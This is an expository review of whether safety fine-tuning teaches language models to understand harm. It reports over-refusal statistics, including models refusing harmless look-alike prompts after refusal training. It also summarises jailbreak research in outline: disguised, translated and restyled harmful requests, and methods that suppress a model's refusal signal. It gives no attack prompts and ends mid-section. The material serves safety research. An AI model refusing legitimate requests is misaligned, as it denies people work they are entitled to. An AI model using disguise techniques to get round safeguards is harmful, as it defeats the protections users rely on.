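# Safety fine-tuning and whether it teaches language models to understand harm

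## What safety fine-tuning is and what understanding harm would require

Safety fine-tuning is any training that a developer gives a language model after its initial training to stop it from helping with harm. Its most visible result is refusal, in which the model declines a dangerous request, often with a brief explanation. Researchers disagree about what this training teaches. A model that declines a request may be responding to the harm the request could do, or only to its resemblance to other requests that were paired with refusals in training, and these look alike on ordinary test questions.

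### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that a network trained this way on enough text can handle a wide range of tasks that nobody trained it for. But it is a poor assistant, because the text it learned from includes harmful material and it can respond to a harmful question with a harmful continuation.

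The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers, token by token. For a prompt x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. The formula is the same whether the example is a recipe or a refusal. To teach refusals, developers mix harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers. It takes surprisingly few. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples, and that was often enough for safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

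Other methods train on comparisons or scores instead of answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares SFT with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and training maximises their average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. SFT on refusals supplies the exact words to imitate and never shows the model its own mistakes. Training with a reward favours any wording that scores well, and what the model learns depends heavily on what the scorer can recognise.

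Developers usually combine these methods. SFT often comes first, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the standard approach as some combination of SFT, RLHF and direct preference optimisation. Some developers run SFT on safety examples both before and after RLHF. A released chatbot has therefore usually been trained with several methods, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one of them.

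A model can also respond safely without refusing, for example by answering a question about a risky activity with safety advice. Researchers commonly report the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers (many papers call it the attack success rate). This measure does not distinguish safe answers from harmful ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for both compliance and harmfulness and found compliance generally higher, so some of the answers counted as compliance were harmless.

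### The critics' claim, in two versions

*StructTransform* (2025) found that models often answered harmful requests restated in an unusual form, and concluded that the models lacked an "understanding" of harmful concepts. The best argument for this conclusion is that SFT rewards the model for producing refusal tokens after certain prompts, and the loss doesn't depend on why the model refuses. Suppose the harmful prompts in the training set share a surface cue, meaning a feature of wording, format or style that accompanies harm in that data but doesn't make a prompt harmful. A model that relies on the cue then fits the data as well as one that relies on the harm. Such a model should answer harmful requests that lack the cue. It should also tend to refuse harmless requests that contain the cue, which is called over-refusal.

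Lu and colleagues explain how refusals spread to harmless prompts. Training a model on one prompt changes its response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally. The researchers measured this similarity on sets of 25 prompts and found that it was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and that it stayed high throughout SFT. Refusals spread to prompts the model already processed similarly, and the training did little to change those similarities.

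Still, the argument from the loss doesn't settle the question. A pretrained model has processed a vast amount of human writing about injury, fraud and cruelty. If it already represents harm internally, the easiest way to fit a set of refusals could be to attach refusing to that representation. This would explain why a few hundred or a thousand examples are enough, since so few could hardly teach the concept from nothing. But a superficial cue would explain it equally well, and only experiments can distinguish the two explanations.

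The claim also has two versions, one about supervised fine-tuning and one about safety fine-tuning of any kind. They are easy to confuse because some papers use "SFT" to mean the first and others use it to mean the second.

The narrower version concerns SFT on refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats a prompt x as the sum of two signals, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem carries the user's intent and φ_surf carries the superficial wording. (The split is conceptual and does not imply that the network contains two such parts.) Refusals in safety datasets tend to open with the same stock sentence before giving the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Through repetition, the model learns to associate the stock sentence with the wording that harmful prompts have in common. If this is the whole problem, developers can fix it by writing different examples.

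The broader version covers every method of safety fine-tuning. The title of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) states it outright, and the models studied in the paper include finished chat models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) also uses the term for supervised training, preference training and unlearning (training meant to remove an ability). StructTransform uses the term even more broadly, applying "SFT" to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its developer's written policies and apply them to the request. Researchers also disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) contrasts those who regard fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around intact abilities with those who find real changes inside the model.

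Evidence for one version of the claim does not necessarily support the other. An experiment that trains a pretrained model only on refusals tests the narrow claim. A failure in a released chatbot is evidence about the broad claim, but it does not reveal which stage of training caused the failure. The broad claim is also much easier to refute, because a single method that produced dependable refusals would disprove it without disproving the narrow claim.

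### Five tests

The claim that a model understands harm is useful only if some result could count against it. Five requirements for understanding recur in the research, and each can be tested on a model.

A model's judgement should stay the same when only the form of a request changes. Whether it is all right to read a flatmate's diary does not depend on whether the question is in English or Welsh, or is multiple-choice. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, philosophers and Google DeepMind researchers writing in *Nature* in 2026 cite work in which models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was open-ended or multiple-choice. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests this requirement by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features of a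 case after changes that should not matter. This method needs no answer key, but a model that refuses everything would also be perfectly consistent.

The judgement should also change when the meaning changes but the wording barely does. "How do I kill a Python process?", an example from Lu and colleagues, is about closing a program. Without the last word, it is about killing a snake. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a failure to track meaning in BERT, an older language model. BERT reached near-human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, but one research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right option. When the group altered the questions so that this cue no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

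The third test is that an internal representation of harm should drive the refusal, because behaviour alone cannot show why a model answers as it does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain what such a representation has to do, using the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared whenever the bridge came up, in many phrasings and languages and even in pictures (sensitivity). It reached full strength only for that bridge (specificity). When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge, so the pattern had a causal role. A representation of harm would have to meet the same three conditions. Showing that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can pick out harmful requests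 is not enough, because the model may not use the information the probe detects.

The fourth requirement is that the behaviour survives unrelated training. A model that has learned to give distances in kilometres should still do so after training on sonnets. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites studies in which a little harmful fine-tuning substantially weakened refusals, and others that found risks even in data that looked benign. This requirement is the weakest of the five as a test of understanding, because people forget things they once understood, and a model could lose the habit of refusing while keeping its representation of harm.

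Last, the model should extend the reasons to new kinds of case. A child who hears that her sister's diary is off limits because it is private should see that the messages on her sister's phone are off limits too. Truly new cases are hard to find because models have been trained on most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), show why novelty matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves stored measurements and gets 83% of the questions right. EQUATION computes the answer from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher, and only a question about a time missing from its table would reveal that it can't work out the answer. A model that has memorized a very large number of refusals could likewise score well on familiar cases.

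### Whether tests could show "genuine" understanding

Some researchers think that no result of this kind would settle whether a model understands harm. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Doubters say that such a model learns the form of language without its meaning because it has no body and no experience. It can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt one. The most radical doubters consider it a category error to say that a model understands anything, so a perfect score on all five tests would be irrelevant to them. Mitchell and Krakauer, who do not go that far, ask whether correlations on a vast enough scale might serve the same function as human concepts, and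 whether it would then still make sense to call them shortcuts.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, have a more practical worry, which is that a model may pass an exam designed for people and still get the concept wrong in some way that no human would. A short exam works on people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. The same exam is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of ways in which language models interpret a concept, is equal to F_h, the set of ways in which humans do, but there is no guarantee that the two sets are equal.

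The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed about 40% of the time at producing examples, and about as often at editing them. They got a little over a quarter of answers wrong when sorting examples from non-examples (a reported rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). The models also contradicted themselves. GPT-4o, for instance, often wrote an example of a concept and then, when asked separately, denied that it was one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. None of the concepts concerned harm. But the point about exams does not depend on the numbers, and it applies directly to safety benchmarks such as HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Anyone would conclude that a person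 who refused all 330 knew what was wrong with them, but the same conclusion about a model needs further support.

Keller and Eisenmann object to the opposite inference, that particular failures show a model has no understanding at all. They argue that understanding comes in degrees, and that a simple training objective does not imply simple internal processing. For example, models that passed a classic test of reasoning about false beliefs failed when an experimenter made the container transparent, which seemed to prove that they could not track beliefs. Later work found that many of the errors disappeared once the question spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, so the models had often been missing that fact. Similarly, a model that answers a disguised harmful request may have failed to decode the disguise, which is a different fault from decoding it and missing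 the danger.

Several recent accounts take intermediate positions. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that these systems often do understand, but in a "fractured" way that only weakly unifies what they know. Beckmann and Queloz find crude heuristics and sophisticated mechanisms in the same model, and prefer to ask which of them is responsible for a particular task. Others remain sceptical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view of Goddu and colleagues that current models generate language with no grounded grasp of meaning or truth.

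Much of this disagreement comes from people using "understanding" in different senses, and Chen and colleagues offer the most useful way to sort them. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do, and model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside. Either kind can also require a certain history of contact with the thing understood, or conscious experience. Of the five tests, the test for an internal cause suits a model-based account and the other four suit an ability-based one. None of them tests for conscious experience, so anyone who thinks understanding requires it will reasonably remain unconvinced. Developers don't need to settle that dispute, but they do have to infer how a model will respond to untested requests from how it responds to tested ones, and evidence about both behaviour and internals makes that inference safer.

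### Having a concept, using it and caring about it

Discussions of whether a model "understands harm" tend to confuse having a concept of harm with caring about it. A con artist can have an excellent concept of harm, and use it to pick his victims, without caring that he harms them.

A model has the concept of harm if something inside it reliably distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It uses the concept, in the sense that matters for safety, if that internal distinction governs whether it helps. A model can have the concept without using it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found that some methods of defeating safeguards suppress a model's internal signal to refuse while its internal signal of harm remains strong. Teaching such a model more about what harm is would not obviously help, but strengthening the link between recognising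 harm and refusing might.

Caring is harder to define. At a minimum, a model that cares would treat harm to someone as a reason against acting, even when no rule mentions the case and other considerations favor acting. The closest research distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the obstacle to testing for competence, the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

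Probes and interventions on a model's activations can show that it has a concept of harm and whether it uses that concept. Refusals that hold across forms, meanings and new cases are good evidence that it does. They are weak evidence that the model cares about harm, because a model that followed a thorough policy of refusing without caring would produce the same refusals. Using the concept may be enough for a developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests. Caring matters more once a model works for hours on its own and comes across harms that nobody asked it about.

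## Building the training set and what its examples leave undecided

Before training a model to refuse, a developer must decide which requests to show it and what answers it should imitate. Those choices determine whether training can teach the model to distinguish harm from the surface cues that accompany it. The developer collects requests, writes the answers, chooses the mix of examples, trains the model, and checks the result.

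### Collecting requests and writing answers

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early open dataset for this purpose in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from Anthropic's transcripts of paid workers trying to get harmful responses out of a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction (from "How do I …?" to "Write a guide to …") and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. The researchers then reviewed the responses by hand. For ordinary requests, they used Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers.

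A random sample contains mostly common kinds of harm and can miss rare ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, selected examples for coverage instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, some with a recognisable subject such as biological weapons. They kept the features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, then picked prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most new features per word. The resulting 1,200 prompts covered 91.7% of the features that another model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random sample of the same size.

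A careful developer also collects harmless requests that look harmful. Li and colleagues used one model to rewrite harmless requests to sound more alarming, and a safety classifier to check whether each one now looked unsafe. If it did, a third model judged whether the request was still harmless, and sent it back for revision if not. An experienced content reviewer examined 200 of the results and accepted 91%. The rest were either harmful or too innocuous to provoke a refusal, so a training set built this way includes some examples that teach the wrong lesson.

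The answers need as much care as the requests. Developers often take them from a stronger model, whose style may differ from that of the model being trained. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this can unexpectedly weaken the model's other abilities. They trained s1.1-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 short refusals. Its average score on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rephrased the same refusals in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers was nearly as high (96.3% instead of 99.5%). *Refuse without Refusal* found that formulaic opening sentences in refusals can also make a model more sensitive to surface cues.

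### Choosing the mix

Published datasets differ enormously in size and content. Li and colleagues compared nine, which ranged from 1,000 examples to 334,000. Four of them contained harmful requests but no harmless look-alikes, two contained only look-alikes, and three contained both. To see what each ingredient contributes, the researchers trained the same Llama 3.1 model on 2,400 examples of different composition and averaged the results over several benchmarks:

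| Training examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Look-alikes only | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Half of each | 95.6% | 72.3% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with look-alikes lowered safety by about two percentage points and raised helpfulness by almost 29 points. A developer who measured only safety would have chosen the model in the top row.

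Developers can also change how much each type of example counts without changing the examples themselves. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes a common way to do this, which multiplies the loss on harmful requests by a number α between 0 and 1 and the loss on harmless requests by 1 − α. The researchers tested the effect on requests they had made harmless by removing only the harmful part of a training prompt. Before training, their model refused fewer than 4% of these requests. With α at 1, so that only refusals counted, it refused all of them, and with α at 0.2 it still refused 71%.

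### Training on the examples

SFT lowers the loss already given for a single answer, averaged over the whole training set:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, which set the probabilities p_θ, and N is the number of examples. The two Σ signs sum over every token of every answer, and yᵢ,ₜ is the token at position t in the answer to request xᵢ. The logarithm is natural, so a token the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

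Bianchi and colleagues used this loss to measure how many refusals a model needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained Falcon and two sizes of LLaMA on the mix. Without safety examples, 44 of LLaMA's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without clearly lowering scores on general benchmarks. But with 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few of these harmless prompts.

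Later researchers used even fewer examples. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as a set of 40,000 did. Li and colleagues' 2,400 examples gave slightly better results than a set of 262,000, both in safety and in answering look-alikes. Xie and colleagues used the fewest, training s1.1-7B on ten examples. The model's share of safe answers rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which dataset the ten came from. However, it had answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard set of look-alikes, before this training, and afterward it answered only 30% to 52% of them.

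So a handful of examples can teach a model to refuse, but not necessarily when to refuse. Lu and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together as training progressed. During the early and middle phases, one model's probability of refusing even a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

### Checking the result

A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on a few requests. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each request. The probability of a refusal must be at least ε_U for each harmful request in the training set and at most ε_H for each harmless one. Each request has a weight that grows as long as the model violates that request's limit. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so the method can relax them with a penalty. In the paper's tests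 on small models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance.

These limits apply only to the requests the developer collected. A model can meet every limit and still follow the wrong rule, as an invented example shows.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. All 50 contain an alarming word, such as "kill" or "steal", and none of the other 950 does. A model could learn to refuse requests with alarming words (the word rule) or to refuse requests whose answers would help cause harm (the harm rule).

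For simplicity, the loss here covers only the first token of each answer, which already shows whether the model is refusing. The word rule and the harm rule lead to the same first token for all 1,000 requests. If a model following either rule gives that token a probability of 0.99, its average loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Because the loss is the same under both rules, the examples give no reason to prefer one to the other.

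Now add 25 harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" A model following the harm rule still gives the right opening a probability of 0.99, and its average loss stays at 0.01. A model following the word rule expects to refuse, and gives the right opening a probability of only 0.01. Each of the new requests adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, so the average becomes

(1,000 × 0.01 + 25 × 4.6) / 1,025 ≈ 0.12

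The 25 requests are 2.4% of the examples but account for about 92% of this loss. Training can now reduce the loss by moving the model away from the word rule. Adding 25 harmful requests in calm language would work equally well, because a model following the word rule would answer them.

As the example shows, training data can distinguish between the two rules only if they include cases where the rules disagree. Another 10,000 requests of the original kind would leave the loss of both rules at 0.01. When developers use demonstrations to teach a model broader values, the examples likewise fit more than one rule.

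Real datasets can contain coincidences almost as perfect as the invented one. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes an audit of data for training safety classifiers, models that judge whether a response is harmful. Among responses to harmful prompts, those with one surface cue were labelled "harmless" every time in one dataset and more than 99% of the time in another. All seven classifiers in the study mislabelled some harmful responses that contained the cue.

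The remedy also worked in a real experiment. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which seldom refuses, on harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two sets of harmless requests to include alongside them. With about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, the model refused nearly all of the look-alikes in a difficult benchmark and 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With only 248 harmless requests that matched the wording of the harmful ones, it refused 59% of the look-alikes and 1% of the mathematics problems. However, its rate of complying with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the 86% before training.

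### What the example leaves out

A real request has many features besides one alarming word. If all 25 look-alikes were about computers, a model could fit them by refusing requests with alarming words unless they were about computers. It could also memorize them. This may be why adding look-alikes from XSTest to the training data gave Lu and colleagues uneven results. On a separate benchmark, the share of look-alikes that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 53%. For Llama-3-8B it stayed at 59%, and for the smallest model it fell slightly.

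The example also leaves out how the model learns. When two rules fit equally well, which one a model learns depends on which is easier to reach from its pretrained state. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, argue that surface cues have the advantage. They followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning for safety. For about the first 40 steps, its safe responses became increasingly dependent on the standard formatting around each request. This dependence then weakened until about step 100, but over-refusal kept rising, which suggested that the model was now relying on sensitive words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and gave the model little more to learn from.

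Their explanation is that networks tend to fit simple features first, and success with those removes the pressure to learn anything more complex. The loss in the invented example shows how this could happen in SFT. When the model gives the right opening a probability p, training pushes up that opening's score with strength 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the push is 0.01, so a model that has already learned the word rule barely changes. A look-alike with p = 0.01 produces a push of 0.99, 99 times as strong.

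Liu and colleagues offer this as an intuitive argument, supported by an analysis of a simplified model. They assume that harmful intent is a more complicated feature than wording, which may not be true if the network already learned to represent harm during pretraining. Bianchi and colleagues found some evidence of such a representation in models trained without safety examples. Such a model usually gave a safe response when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write in support of the claim. It seems to have had some relevant judgement that did not control what it would write, although disagreeing with hateful opinions could itself be a shallow habit.

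Refusing, too, is available before safety training. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a model with only pretraining refused both harmful and harmless requests when its answer began with an apology. SFT therefore doesn't have to teach a model how to refuse. It has to teach it when, and that is the part for which the choice of examples matters. (The experiment doesn't show that the pretrained model was unable to tell the requests apart, since the apology may have overridden any sensitivity to harm.)

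### The mismatch account

Safety-trained models often remain capable in areas where their refusals fail. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attribute this to pretraining covering a far larger and more varied range of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to understand requests in forms that never appeared with a refusal, and it may answer a harmful request written in one of those forms. Separately, they note that training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to be safe.

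Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design tests for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and their methods got answers to more than 96% of the harmful prompts. This supported the ideas only indirectly, because they had no access to either model's training data. A comparison between models gave more specific evidence, as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions in one unusual form, while the more capable GPT-4 could follow them but had weaker safeguards for that form. They concluded that greater scale alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because each new ability needs its own protection. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself.

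Two later experiments support this account with better controls, because the researchers chose the training data themselves. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. If refusals transfer imperfectly even from a question to an instruction, it is unsurprising that they fail across larger differences.

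In the other experiment, Li and colleagues picked prompts by their number of new features without dividing by length. This favoured long prompts, which tend to be harmful requests in disguise. Compared with random selection, it cut unsafe answers to disguised requests from 24% to 17% on one benchmark, but raised unsafe answers to plain requests from 1.7% to 5.8% on another. The refusals were strongest on the kinds of request that the training set contained.

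This account explains over-refusal less well. If refusals simply generalized less widely than abilities, ten examples should not have made s1.1-7B refuse between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Refusals seem to spread very easily to requests that sound like the training examples, but poorly to the same request in a new form. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the effects of training spread between prompts that the model processes similarly. A larger safety dataset will therefore help only if it includes prompts that the model processes differently from those it has already seen.

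### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If a refusal is one such format, the hypothesis would explain why refusals generalize less widely than abilities. The model would learn its abilities from the whole of pretraining but learn when to refuse from only a few examples.

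The researchers tested the hypothesis by training a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better. Just 13 of the examples concerned toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten malicious ones, and it was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to establish much, but the failures are what one would expect from a model that had learned how to word a refusal and only roughly when to give one.

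Critics have pointed out that the hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that its proponents never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and that they rely on three different kinds of evidence. Some of it shows that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, some that changing a few parameters is enough, and some that a well-written prompt is. The paper offers a formal definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. A developer who trains on 100,000 examples may change a model much more than one who trains on ten, even if both models refuse the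 same test questions.

Xie and colleagues take their ten-example result as support for a version of the hypothesis in which safety training activates knowledge the model already has. Their other results complicate this. On one dataset, the model answered 44% of the XSTest prompts after training on ten examples and 81% after training on all 959. The ten were all harmful requests, whereas the full set also included harmless ones, with reasoning about whether each request was harmful. The additional examples therefore taught the model something about when to refuse, not just a format. Training on the full set also reduced the model's average score on the reasoning tests from 57.8% to 21.1%. A change of format alone should not do that, but the score was 42.3% when the training answers were in the model's own words, so much of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar style.

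The mismatch account suggests that developers should collect harmful requests in as many forms as the model can understand, while the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests using a small number of very good examples. Li and colleagues' results suggest combining these approaches in a small set that covers many kinds of harm and includes cases close to the boundary. But neither account determines whether a model has learned the word rule or the harm rule. A model could learn to link its refusal format to a concept of harm as easily as to an alarming word, and a model that recognises harm in familiar forms could still miss it in a form that its safety training never covered.

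## Testing whether refusals survive a change of form

The first requirement for understanding is that a judgement should stay the same when only the form of a request changes. A developer can test this by giving a model the same harmful request in two forms. If the model refuses one and answers the other, its response depended on something other than the harm. Changing only the form is harder than it sounds, however, and some of the most alarming published results come from tests that also changed something else.

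### What a fair test needs

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define the property in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. Suppose a linking M pairs every request in one set with a request in another that means the same thing and is equally harmful. A model is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either request in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. A single pair with only one safe response breaks this guarantee, so in practice researchers report how often it fails.

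Average rates can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in each form. It may have answered the same ten requests both times, or a different ten each time. A paired test therefore counts the requests that the model refused in the first form but answered in the second, and separately counts those it answered in the first but refused in the second. The sum of the two counts measures inconsistency, and the difference shows whether the model answers more harmful requests in one form than in the other.

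Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used both counts in the best-controlled study of this kind. In one of their comparisons, translating the requests led a model to give harmful answers to 24 that it had handled safely in the original, while 2 went the other way. If translation made no difference, each of these 26 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be

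2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + C(26, 2)] / 2²⁶ = 704 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.00001

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 26. (This is McNemar's test.) The effect in that comparison was almost certainly real.

The researcher should write the second form of each request before testing. If the model under test has to restate the request itself, the result depends on both its skill at restating and its willingness to help, and a safety-trained model may refuse to restate a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues sent identical text to every model. They produced three of their four new forms with translation software and fixed rules, which avoided refusals at that step.

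Testers must then check that the rewritten requests kept their meaning. Zhou and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it rated the intent as intact in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the versions that put the request as an indirect question. Some of those had become milder, more abstract questions. Answering an abstract question is not necessarily a failure, so counting every such answer as one will overstate the effect of form.

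The model must also be able to read the second form, or its failure to understand a request will be mistaken for safety. When Broomfield and colleagues presented requests as images, models complied with 22% of those in English and only 9% of those in two languages that are rare in training data. The lower rate isn't good evidence of better safety, because the models properly understood only 3% of the image requests in those languages, compared with 45% when the requests were plain text.

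Most studies use a language model to judge whether each response is harmful. People need to check a sample of its labels in every form, because a judge that is reliable in English may mislabel responses in another language. Zhou and colleagues had an annotator label 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.92 for English responses, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for a mixture of the two. A keyword detector was useless by comparison, as it labelled fewer than 1% of the responses unsafe.

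Models can also give different answers to the same request, so a model tested on five forms has five chances to fail even if form has no effect. To measure this variation, Zhou and colleagues sent two of their models each request five times in its original wording, using the least random output setting. One model worded its answer differently in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's safety verdict did not change for any of the 370 requests. Random variation in the answers is therefore very unlikely to explain any differences between forms in those two models.

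Finally, the test needs harmless requests in the same forms. These show whether the model can follow instructions in those forms at all, and whether it refuses requests because they are harmful or because their form is unusual. In one of Broomfield and colleagues' tests, a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual forms. A test with only harmful requests would have counted every refusal as a success.

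### How much form matters under these controls

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four other forms. They counted an answer as harmful only if it contained usable harmful content. For harmless requests, they used the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original wording | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Harmless requests newly refused in some form |
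|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No new form was consistently more dangerous than the original wording. Of 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the new form made the model safer. Many of the comparisons involved too few changes to detect a modest effect. However, each model failed on different requests in different forms. For between 5% and 13% of the requests, the model responded safely to the original but gave a harmful answer to at least one new form. Whether the model refused depended on the form for between 15% and 39% of the requests.

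GPT-4o's failures in the five forms also overlapped a good deal. If they had been independent, about 26% of requests would have gotten a harmful answer in at least one form, but the actual figure was 12.4%. Some requests were much more likely than others to get a harmful answer whatever their form, so the content mattered as well.

Changing the form made models start refusing harmless requests about as often as it made them start answering harmful ones (last column). This complicates any conclusion about safety training, because it suggests that models are generally unstable in how they respond to wording and that unsafe answers are one symptom. However, the two rates are only roughly comparable because the harmful and harmless requests covered different topics. The range of forms was also narrow, since three of the four new ones relied on the same Chinese translation software.

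### Wording that sets only the style of the answer

People often specify an answer's style as well as its content. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the first four words set the style and the last two give the content. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Style Breaks Safety* whether such style wording affects refusals when the content is harmful.

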